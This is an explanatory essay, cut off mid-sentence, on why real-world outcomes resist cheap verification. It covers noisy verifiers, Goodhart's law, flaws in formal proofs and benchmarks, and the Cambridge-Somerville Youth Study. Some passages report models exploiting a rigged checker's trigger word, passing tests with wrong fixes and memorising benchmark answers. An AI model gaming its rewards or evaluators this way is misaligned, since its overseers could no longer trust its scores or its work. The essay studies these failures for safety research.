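# Why Good Real-World Outcomes Are Hard to Verify Cheaply, and What That Means for Powerful AI Search

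## Search, verifiers and good outcomes: the terms of the problem

In artificial intelligence, search (also called optimisation) is any process that generates many candidates and keeps the ones that score best. The candidates can be chess moves, proofs, computer programs, essays or plans of action. The verifier is whatever assigns the scores. It can be a program, a person, a trained model or a measurement of the world.

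Search works best when verification is fast, inexpensive, repeatable and closely tied to what people want. A proof checker meets these conditions. No comparable check exists for whether a school reform helped the children or a company's new strategy was wise, yet such outcomes are a large part of what people would like powerful AI systems to bring about. Public policy and medicine have long faced this difficulty. AI makes it more serious because a search over millions of candidates relies on its verifier much more heavily than a committee choosing among four proposals does.

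### How generate-and-score search works

Search can happen during training or at run time. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, the model writes several answers to one problem, the verifier scores each, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high scorers more probable. After many thousands of rounds, the model directly produces the kind of answer it once found by chance. In run-time search, the model stays fixed and the system selects among its outputs. The simplest version, best-of-n sampling, draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score. A planning system drafts many courses of action, scores the predicted result of each, and carries out the one that scores highest.

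Language model training mostly uses two kinds of verifier. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) distinguishes training against a learned judge from training against a program. The learned judge, called a reward model, is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which they would choose, and it then scores huge numbers of answers that nobody reads. The program might run unit tests on code or check for an exact match with a known answer, and its score is called a verifiable reward.

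A search can improve on its candidate generator only through the verifier's scores. If the verifier gave every candidate the same score, the search would return a random draw from the generator, however many candidates it examined. A good generator may still yield a good answer, but the search would not have improved it.

The score usually measures a proxy, something that stands in for what people want. For example, clicks stand in for interest and exam marks for learning. A search over-optimises when it pushes the proxy so hard that its score keeps rising while what people want stalls or falls. Verma describes a training run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while the model's accuracy fell.

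In *The Bitter Lesson*, a famous short case for relying on search, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit growing computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. His examples are chess, where deep search defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, Go some 20 years later, speech recognition and computer vision. Results in all of these are easy to check, because the rules of chess and Go determine who won, and a transcript or a labelled photograph shows whether the machine recognised the word or the object. Computer-checked proofs, which Sutton does not discuss, have the same advantage. His history is therefore good evidence about search with a reliable verifier, but it does not show what more computing power achieves without one.

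### What makes a task checkable

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. By his account, a task is easier to verify when everyone agrees on what a good solution is (objective truth), checking a solution takes seconds (fast), many solutions can be checked at once (scalable), the check closely tracks a solution's quality (low noise), and solutions can be ranked by quality instead of only passing or failing (continuous reward).

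Sudoku clearly has the first four properties. The rules define a correct grid, a computer can check one in far less than a second and millions in parallel, and a grid that passes is correct. Whether Sudoku has the fifth is less clear, because a finished grid is either right or wrong. One could count how many of the 27 rows, columns and boxes are correct, but a grid with only two faults may be far from the solution. Wei concedes that most AI benchmarks also lack this property, but notes that averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems gives a usable gradient.

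Suppose the claim is "this policy made people's lives better" and the policy is a childcare subsidy. The claim has no objective truth that everyone accepts. Some parents value the extra income, others would have preferred time at home, and taxpayers without children have their own view, so people can agree on every fact and still differ on whether lives improved. The claim is also slow to verify. Wei's example of a claim that is easier to make than to check is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test on a general population. The effects of childcare on children may take decades to appear. Analysts can use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that stands for the later result, but then somebody has to verify the surrogate.

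Scale is a problem for a different reason. A computer can check a million Sudoku grids at once, but a country can try only a handful of policies, and no family can live both with the subsidy and without it. Evaluators can't observe the counterfactual, what would have happened otherwise, so they have to estimate it from other families or other years. These estimates are noisy because wages, illnesses and house prices affect people's lives far more than most policies do. The policy does seem to have the property that a Sudoku only half has, a way to rank candidates, since anyone can ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10 and rank policies by the average. But that ranking is subject to all the problems with the previous four properties.

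Wei adds that people can improve verifiability by doing work in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a thorough set of tests does the same for code. For the subsidy, the nearest thing to an answer key is a large trial with a long follow-up. But people can use the same answer key to check any number of attempts at a maths problem, while a trial mostly provides evidence about the one policy tested. A search that proposed ten thousand variants of the subsidy would need close to ten thousand trials, or a model to predict their results, and that model would again be a proxy.

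### Is checking easier than producing?

Judging may still be easier than doing. Many people who cannot cook can tell when a meal is good. Computer science has a similar formal idea. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and most researchers believe that some of these problems are very hard to solve.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that this proves little, because NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is that writing a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops running, is trivial, but no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

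Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, replied that the example depends on borderline cases, which whoever delegates a task can refuse. A worker asked for a pile of sand more than six inches tall can make one twelve inches tall. If the pile that arrives is 6.0000001 inches, the customer can ask for a taller one instead of buying a better ruler. Likewise, someone who wanted a program that halts and received one whose halting depends on a deep question in logic can say "try again". He also argued from everyday experience that reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it, and that investigators often catch fraud with a small part of the effort that went into it.

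Wentworth replied that checking becomes hard when there is an adversary, possibly an implicit one, because the check must then hold up against every input the adversary might choose. Reviewing papers is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. An adversary would also look for candidates that fool both the formal test and the person, who would then see no borderline case to send back.

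Christiano granted that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software. But he argued that AI systems can search for flaws, and that a correct claim about a particular flaw is usually easy to check. He had read entries from a contest for deceptively harmful code and found that laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once someone pointed them out. Wentworth replied that people would mostly miss the counterexamples even if they were common. Christiano answered that software offers a test, because an attack can demonstrate a vulnerability that people doubt. Another participant pointed out that finding and fixing flaws one by one never by itself establishes that none remain, and neither Christiano nor Wentworth resolved this difficulty.

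The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy added the technical correction that, for a fixed problem and a free choice of proof system, verifying is never harder than generating, because the checker can run the generator's own procedure and see whether it succeeds. This is true, but it helps only a checker who can run that procedure, and a person judging the work of a much more capable system cannot.

Christiano's rule of rejecting whatever one cannot check seems sound where checkable candidates exist. For example, plenty of halting programs obviously halt. A product of two primes can be very hard to recognise, but whoever made it can supply the two factors. Plans for good outcomes are different, because nobody can supply a checkable proof that, say, a childcare policy will improve lives over 20 years. An evaluator who rejected every plan without such a proof would reject them all and be left with narrower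 tasks.

A search can act as an adversary to the verifier without any intention to deceive, because keeping the highest-scoring of many candidates favours the ones the verifier overrates. The resulting loss can be calculated.

### What an imperfect verifier costs

Suppose the true values of the candidates follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The verifier gives each candidate a score of $V + E$, where $V$ is the candidate's true value and $E$ is a normally distributed error, independent of $V$, with standard deviation $s$. A search draws 1,000 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.

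With a perfect verifier, $s = 0$, the winner is the largest of 1,000 normal draws. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the expected maximum of n such draws, $(0.2069 \ln \ln n + 0.942)^4$, which is about 3.24 for n = 1,000. Verifier error raises the standard deviation of the scores to $\sqrt{1+s^2}$. The expected maximum grows in proportion to the standard deviation, as *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* (gwern.net) explains, so the expected winning score is about $3.24\sqrt{1+s^2}$. For normal variables, the expected true value behind a score is the score divided by $1+s^2$, so the winner's expected true value is about $3.24/\sqrt{1+s^2}$.

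| Verifier | Expected winning score | Expected true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| Error as large as the spread of true values | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| Error three times as large | 10.25 | a little over 1.02 |

The third search has the least accurate verifier and the highest winning score. Anyone who saw only the scores would conclude that it had gone three times as well as the first, but nine tenths of its winning score is error. Adding candidates improves the result less than reducing the verifier's error does. Raising the number of candidates from 1,000 to a million lifts the true value in the third case from about 1.02 to about 1.54, while reducing the error until its spread equals that of the true values lifts it to 2.29 with the original thousand.

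Gao, Schulman and Hilton use the same toy model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), and say that part of the optimisation selects for noise. Some evidence suggests that the toy model resembles practice. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons, using a much larger model to stand in for true preferences. They found that optimising against the small models behaves much like choosing among independent normal draws using noisy feedback. They also prove that, in this simplified setting, the gain over the starting model can grow no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, however far training moves the model, because the comparisons contain limited information.

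### Heavy tails and Goodhart's law

In the example with normal distributions, a bad verifier wastes most of the search, but more search always helps a little. That result depends on the shape of the error distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve; formally, its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Financial returns are a standard example.

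A candidate can reach a score of 10 through different combinations of value and error. If both are standard normal, a value of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a value of 0 with an error of 10, because each further step into a normal tail reduces the probability density by a larger factor than the last. High-scoring candidates therefore have a good deal of both. But if value is still normal and the density of the error falls off only as the inverse fourth power of its size, a value of 0 with an error of 10 becomes some 17,000 times as likely as a value of 5 with an error of 5, and the imbalance grows at higher scores.

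*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result. If the error is independent of true value and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the tail of true value, then the expected value of candidates above a score threshold returns to the average of all candidates as the threshold rises. Moderate selection can still help, but the gain disappears as selection becomes extreme. If the error is independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, expected value rises without bound. When the error is heavy-tailed, a common safeguard, penalizing the model for moving far from the original, does not solve the problem. A model that has hardly changed can still get a high average score by very occasionally producing an output with an enormous mistaken score.

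Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. They could not search all possible outputs, and they warn that future sources of reward may differ. They also doubt that real errors are independent of value.

Results like these give a precise form to Goodhart's law. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is usually credited to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, but *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces the rewording to Keith Hoskin and credits Strathern with popularizing it.

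*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure further does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. For thick-tailed errors, the paper gives a rough guide to how selective one can safely be. If measure and goal have a correlation of 0.9, choosing a group smaller than the top 49 per cent can already be counterproductive. Choosing the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. Strong selection is much safer in the normal example, where the top scorer out of 1,000 still had a true value of 2.29, even though error of equal spread reduces the correlation to 0.71.

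Error that is independent of a candidate's true value can make a search useless or undo its earlier gains, but it cannot make the winner worse, on average, than a random candidate. That can happen only if the error depends on the value. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which worse candidates tend to be overestimated more, so the expected value of the high scorers falls towards the minimum. Under one setting of their model, doubling the required score cuts that expected value to a quarter. Errors in judging plans probably also depend on the plans' value in some way. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier and more informal account of the heavy-tail results, points out that ambitious plans have larger effects and are also harder to evaluate. One reviewer of that post went further and argued that highly skilled manipulation in a proposal would completely break the usual link between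 its quality and its rating.

### The question

A verifier for good real-world outcomes faces several obstacles at once. Results come late, and judging them requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observes. The people affected disagree about what counts as good. Evaluators, whether people or AI systems, can be misled, and in some experiments scores have kept rising after quality began to fall. A plan may also depend on what Christiano calls inaccessible information, facts that a model may use but its evaluators cannot check.

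One response is to aim search only at checkable subgoals, which are goals whose achievement a quick, simple test can confirm, such as a proof of a given theorem or a repair that makes a program pass its tests. A more ambitious response is to aim it at an aligned objective, a goal whose full pursuit would be good by the standards of the people it affects. Getting such an objective slightly wrong may be worse than not trying. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets out conditions under which a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed, imperfectly specified outcome provably tends towards catastrophe, even though random behaviour would be safe. The paper also finds that limiting capability by the right amount yields valuable outcomes. Can people aim strong search at an aligned objective, or only at checkable subgoals?

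## Proofs and software tests: where cheap checking works and where it stops

Mathematics with a proof checker is the strongest case for letting a search run freely. Lean, a widely used proof checker, is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A user first states the theorem. Each step of the proof must then follow from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if even one step out of 100,000 breaks the rules. It applies the same test whether a mathematician worked out the steps or a language model guessed them.

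This comes very close to the errorless verifier in the calculation above, so a search for a proof of a fixed statement can use as much computing power as is available. A million failed attempts would waste only computing time. A hard enough search might still find a bug in the kernel or add the theorem itself as an axiom. Lean can list the axioms a proof relies on, which exposes the added one. The same proof can also be run through independently written checkers, so a bug would do harm only if all of them shared it.

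Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, expert readers found a gap that took about a year to repair. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new model put the proof into a form a computer can check in 30 hours. According to Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched*, a team of 1,000 AI agents did it with very little human intervention. People can trust the result without reading all the agents' work, but someone still has to read the statement they proved to confirm that it is Fermat's Last Theorem.

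The kernel does not check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. If someone left the word "positive" out of Fermat's theorem, the formal version would be false, since $0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3$. Lean's natural numbers start at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and an ordinary formula copied without allowing for this can change meaning. Contradictory conditions are a more serious problem for a search. A theorem about every whole number that is both above 5 and below 3 is true whatever it asserts, because there are no such numbers, and a search will prove it at once.

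Such mistakes are common. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic verifiers, describes an audit of five formal-proof benchmarks that reported 4,833 faults, 398 of them proved mechanically. Some statements were empty and others impossible to prove. The survey also covers a system that translates answers into formal statements and then proves them. Only 84.5 per cent of the answers it accepted were correct. A search that writes its own formal statements therefore has a much weaker verifier than one that must prove a statement people have already examined.

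Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem matters. It accepts any valid proof, whether of 2 + 2 = 4 or of Fermat's Last Theorem, so a search rewarded for each new theorem would produce trivial ones endlessly. Mathematicians had judged the famous conjectures important long before any machine started work on them.

### How test suites go wrong

Few programs come with a proof of correctness. Programmers usually write tests instead, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A test suite covers a tiny part of the inputs a program might receive, so code can pass and still fail on inputs nobody tried. A test suite can also reject good code if a test requires a detail that wasn't in the task description.

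SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that OpenAI released in 2024, was for a time the standard measure of AI programming. Each problem comes from a real issue in an open-source project. The model is given the issue's description and the code from before the original fix. The model's fix must pass two sets of hidden tests, one to check that the issue is fixed and one to check that the rest of the program still works.

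OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not share. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails immediately. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description left out. In one case, a programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three although the description covered only one.

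A model had struggled with these problems, so the share of faulty ones in the full set is probably lower. But 59.4 per cent of 138 is 82 problems, so at least 16 per cent of the full set is faulty. The research group Epoch AI had confidently put the figure at 5 to 10 per cent. Memorisation also distorted the scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning included a parameter, remembered from the software's release notes, that the hidden tests required.

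OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best scores rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro and, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 per cent of its tasks are also broken. Some reject correct work and others accept incomplete work, so OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Two rounds of expert effort had failed to produce reliable tests for a few hundred small, well-documented repairs.

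More search makes it easier to find wrong solutions that pass the checks. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, an attacker found a wrong repair that passed the tests on 18.4 per cent of sampled SWE-bench Verified problems with a single attempt, and on 28.5 per cent with repeated attempts. When language models wrote extra tests to catch wrong repairs, 61.9 per cent of those tests were defective and rejected the correct repair.

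### Training on an imperfect checker

The same errors affect training, where the checker's verdict is the reward. Suppose a checker passes a wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$ and fails a right one with probability $\rho^-$. A right answer then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference between them is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-,$$

and this is all that training has to learn from. If the checker passes 10 per cent of wrong answers and fails 20 per cent of right ones, $J$ is 0.7, and the theory that Gupta and Joshi summarise predicts that learning slows roughly in proportion. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse.

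Some models can learn even when many of their rewards are randomly wrong. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test rose from 4.82 to 72.02 per cent although the experimenters had reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of the questions. With correct rewards, it reached 75.85 per cent. Another model collapsed when they reversed the rewards on 30 per cent.

An error that the model can learn to trigger is much more dangerous. Researchers rigged a checker so that it could reward wrong answers containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy on simple arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with an unrigged checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. Ordinary checkers have less dramatic faults. Those that compare a final answer with a key mostly err by rejecting good answers, as when the key says "1/2" and the model writes "0.5".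 In another experiment, a leaky set of software tests raised the training score but did not change accuracy on other problems. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Auditing a checker by its error rate can therefore miss the danger, because the model may learn to exploit a rare fault.

### Passing the tests and being wanted

Even faultless tests would show only that code works. Maintainers, who decide what goes into a software project, also care whether other people can read and change the code later. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared the two standards in its *Research Update* (2025) by manually reviewing an AI agent's work on 18 tasks. The code often worked, but its tests, formatting or general quality still needed improvement before anyone could use it.

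In a later, larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes, without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and approved 68 per cent of those. METR used this figure as the baseline, so a model whose changes were approved 34 per cent of the time would score 50. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Models scored on average 24 points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the automatic one. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, while others broke other code or did not fix the problem.

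METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, conditions few human programmers work under, and the newest of them dates from 2025. The maintainers were also unreliable judges, since they rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had accepted. Their judgement is closer than the tests to what people want from code, but it is slower, more expensive and noisier.

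Maintainers can write down their standards beforehand, which keeps their judgement and avoids the wait. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, turning their standards into criteria that tests, scripts and language models can apply. Some criteria are blockers, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. One check runs the model's own tests on the original faulty code, where they should fail, and another limits how much of the project a change may touch. The people who wrote each task also tried to pass it with bad code, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might.

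One of the tasks asks for a new function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is identical, so no test of behaviour would catch this, but if someone later changed where the new function sends its warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. A maintainer had anticipated this and made it a blocker.

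Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) extends the method to larger changes and more projects, with 43 per cent more blocking criteria. In October 2026 Cognition reported a top score of 45.5 per cent, for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 54.6 per cent on the previous version. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1 per cent in November, Mint reported. These scores are weighted totals of the criteria each solution meets, not the share of solutions that maintainers would accept.

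Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a benchmark that goes beyond software to measure real, economically valuable remote work. The benchmark gives AI agents freelance projects that clients once paid people to do, and human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects when the benchmark appeared in October 2025. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

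That is a very fast rise for work that no program can grade. But *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job. The judges also see only the finished product, so they can compare an advertising video with a professional's but do not find out whether it sold anything.

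### Does skill on checkable tasks carry over?

Developers can train on mathematics and code almost without limit, because checking the answers takes little effort. If the resulting skill spreads to everything else, the shortage of good verifiers might matter less than it seems to. In June 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord took the view that other tasks improve less. Anthropic describes general progress, listing better coding, reasoning and vision in its November models, along with three working electronic devices designed from scratch, two solved problems in the physics of black holes and advances in robotics. The list is varied, but most of it comes with a fairly clear test, such as whether a device works. The examples are therefore better evidence that skill spreads between fields than that it spreads from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones.

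In METR's November 2026 results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In METR's original results this length doubled every four months. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. After 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company now improves its AI about twice as fast as a year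 earlier, but 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* notes that this estimate applies only to tasks that are easy to measure.

In the study of maintainers, models' scores rose about 9.6 points a year more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the automatic tests. METR treats this as weak evidence, because the difference shrinks and is no longer statistically significant when the comparison includes only models that were the best of their time.

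These findings suggest that skill carries over, but only partly. Ord's claim about the rate of improvement is harder to settle than the claim that judgement lags behind, because nobody has a common scale for a working program and a useful research idea. The rise on the Remote Labor Index shows that AI can improve quickly at work that has no automatic check. Training on code may not have caused that improvement, though, since developers may also train on similar projects with human or AI graders.

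Even complete transfer would only improve the candidates the search generates. Someone who asked for a thousand plans for a childcare subsidy would still need a way to tell which was best.

### Proofs about the physical world

A more ambitious proposal is to use proofs to check an AI system's effects on the world. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their design needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier must then produce a proof, open to inspection, that the system will meet the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

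Engineers already prove things about software in this way. For example, the operating-system kernel seL4 has a proof that its code does what its specification requires, assuming the hardware works as described. That assumption sometimes fails. In 2014, researchers showed that a program can flip bits in neighbouring rows of a memory chip by repeatedly reading one row. One program could therefore alter another's memory despite a logically valid proof that it never can.

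A little probability theory shows how much depends on the model. Suppose the proof establishes that, according to the model, the chance of harm is at most $\varepsilon$. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probability that the model gives to any event and the event's real probability. Then the real chance of harm is at most

$$\varepsilon + \delta.$$

If the proof puts the risk at one in a million but the model may be wrong by one percentage point, the guaranteed limit on the risk is only about one per cent. No proof can supply this model error, $\delta$, so people have to estimate it by observing the world. They also have to estimate it for the particular plan the search selects, because a search for plans the model rates as safe and effective will favour those where the model is mistaken, just as it favours candidates that a noisy verifier overrates.

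Andrew Dickson made this kind of objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that proofs are about symbols, while the dangers people most want to rule out involve systems such as human bodies and societies, which nobody can model in enough detail or measure precisely enough to start the calculation. A formal definition of harm, like a formal theorem statement, can also fail to capture what people meant, and people agree less about what counts as harm than mathematicians usually do about what a theorem means.

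Dalrymple and his co-authors argue that a model need cover only what matters for a particular task, and that it may be approximate if it represents its uncertainty accurately. Designers can make the model deliberately pessimistic, and a monitor can hand control to a simpler backup system when observations stop matching the model. People can also inspect and criticise an explicit model, which they cannot do with the billions of numbers inside a neural network.

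The reply is convincing for some engineering problems. ARIA, a British research agency, started a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by Dalrymple, to develop the necessary tools for applications such as controlling electricity grids. The physics of a grid is well understood, engineers broadly agree on what counts as a failure, and instruments show within seconds if the model is going wrong. A childcare subsidy has none of these advantages. Nobody has a tested model of how families will respond to it over 20 years, and the specification would have to state whose losses count as harm.

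## Delay and missing comparisons: the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study and AI trained on forecasts

Good evidence about how a programme changed people's lives over decades is rare, because someone has to plan for it before the programme begins. Richard Clarke Cabot, a Harvard physician, planned for it in 1935. He believed that a steady adult friend could keep a poor boy out of trouble, and he gave $500,000 for an experiment to test this. The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, named after two neighbouring cities in Massachusetts, was the first randomised experiment in criminology, and researchers have followed its boys for more than 70 years.

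### The experiment and its follow-ups

Cabot's staff recruited 650 boys aged 5 to 13 from working-class districts. Teachers considered roughly half of them "difficult" and half "average". Psychologists rated every boy on 142 variables, including health, aggressiveness and his father's occupation, and used the ratings to form 325 pairs of similar boys (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019, *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality 72 Years*). A coin toss then decided which boy in each pair would get help, and the other received no special services. From June 1939 each treated boy had a paid counsellor, who visited about twice a month, tutored him, took him on trips and advised his parents. Treated boys stayed in the programme for an average of five and a half years.

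Wartime shortages forced the staff to cut the study to 253 pairs in 1942. Whenever they dropped a boy, they dropped his partner too, which kept the groups comparable. The programme ended in December 1945.

The early results showed little difference between the groups. *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 1948, 96 of the boys in the original treatment group had appeared in court, against 92 controls. By 1956, when the participants were in their twenties, 107 treated men and 95 controls had a conviction for a serious crime, although the treated men had fewer convictions in total (315 against 344). None of these differences was statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced them. A supporter of the programme could still have pointed out in 1948 that only 8 treated boys had gone to institutions for older offenders, compared with 15 controls.

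Joan McCord, a criminologist who had worked on the 1956 follow-up as a graduate student, returned to the men in 1975. She was convinced that the programme had done good and that computers would help her find the benefits. Her team searched court, hospital and death records, and more than 340 of the men answered questionnaires or gave interviews. Most of the treated men remembered the programme warmly. About two thirds felt it had helped them, according to NZ Skeptics' *Is Counselling Useful?* (1995). McCord's research assistant recalled in Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts* that some said they would have gone to prison without their counsellors.

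However, *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (McCord, 1978) found from the records that the treated men had done worse than the controls in crime, health, death, occupational status and job satisfaction. They were more likely to show signs of alcoholism or mental illness and to have died before 35. Northeastern University's *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study* reports that they had not done better on any outcome. Nearly equal numbers had criminal records, 182 treated men and 183 controls, but 78 per cent of the treated offenders had committed at least two crimes, compared with 67 per cent of the control offenders. McCord was so surprised that she started the analysis again from scratch.

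### How strong is the evidence of harm?

McCord's best-known result about crime is less solid than it looks, because it compares only the men who had offended at least once. By the same figures, about 56 per cent of all 253 treated men had committed two or more crimes, compared with 49 per cent of all 253 controls. In a simple test that ignores the pairing, a difference this large would arise by chance about 9 per cent of the time, above the usual limit of 5 per cent. The finding has also been exaggerated in retelling. Her son told Freakonomics Radio that the treated men did significantly worse on all seven main measures, which is hard to reconcile with a table in which as many controls as treated men had criminal records.

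The 1978 analysis also had a flaw. Zimmerman, Welsh and Zane, explaining in a conference abstract why they were reanalysing the data, point out that McCord kept a man in the comparison even when she could not trace his partner. If the untraced men in one group differed from those in the other, the comparison would be biased. McCord dealt with this in 1981 by using 241 complete pairs, and still found harm. Of the treated men, 42 per cent had a bad outcome, compared with 32 per cent of the controls. She defined a bad outcome as a conviction for a serious crime, death before 35, or a diagnosis of alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression.

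Another doubt is whether the two groups of boys started out alike. Coin tosses make groups alike on average, but any particular set of tosses can favour one group. The criminologist Denise Gottfredson noticed that the differences before treatment favoured the control group on 19 of 20 variables, though each difference was small. For example, 31 per cent of the treated boys had an absent father, against 23 per cent of the controls. But fewer of the treated boys had an unemployed father, 8 per cent against 19 per cent.

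The 2019 study returned to the death records and found that 231 of the 253 treated men and 215 of the 253 controls had died by the end of 2017. Welsh and colleagues estimated that, among the pairs in which they could trace both men, the treated men were 1.05 times as likely to have died (95 per cent confidence interval 0.99 to 1.11). Before the age of 40, 18 treated men and 14 controls had died, a difference also well within the range of chance. The team concluded that the excess of early deaths had not persisted and may have been a one-off.

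This weakens the claim that the programme shortened lives. It does not affect the results on crime, alcohol and mental illness, because the team examined only deaths. Counting deaths is also an insensitive test by now, because the men were born around 1930 and most have died. Of the 235 controls in complete pairs, 210 were dead, so the ratio would have been only 1.12 even if every treated man had died. The men's ages at death are more informative. They gave an estimated death rate 18 per cent higher among the treated, with an interval from 2 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher, which is compatible with no effect and with a substantial one.

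The evidence that the programme failed to help is therefore much firmer than the evidence that it did harm, though harm still seems more likely than benefit. Nobody knows how the programme might have caused harm, either. McCord came to suspect the summer camps, where troubled boys could encourage one another's bad behaviour, and the harm appeared to be concentrated among boys who had attended. But counsellors chose who went to camp, not at random, so the effect of the camps can't be separated from the effect of whatever made counsellors pick those boys.

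### The comparison nobody can observe

In the usual notation, $Y_i(1)$ is what happens to boy $i$ if he gets a counsellor and $Y_i(0)$ is what happens to the same boy if he does not. The effect of the programme on him is

$$\tau_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0).$$

Let $D_i$ be 1 if he was treated and 0 if he was not. Researchers then observe

$$Y_i = D_i\,Y_i(1) + (1-D_i)\,Y_i(0),$$

which is one of the two outcomes and never both. The statistician Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986. A man who says he would have gone to prison without his counsellor is guessing at his own $Y_i(0)$. He may be right, but he has never seen it, and neither has anyone else.

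Researchers can estimate only averages over groups, and comparing groups introduces a problem of its own. The difference between the average outcomes of treated and untreated people is

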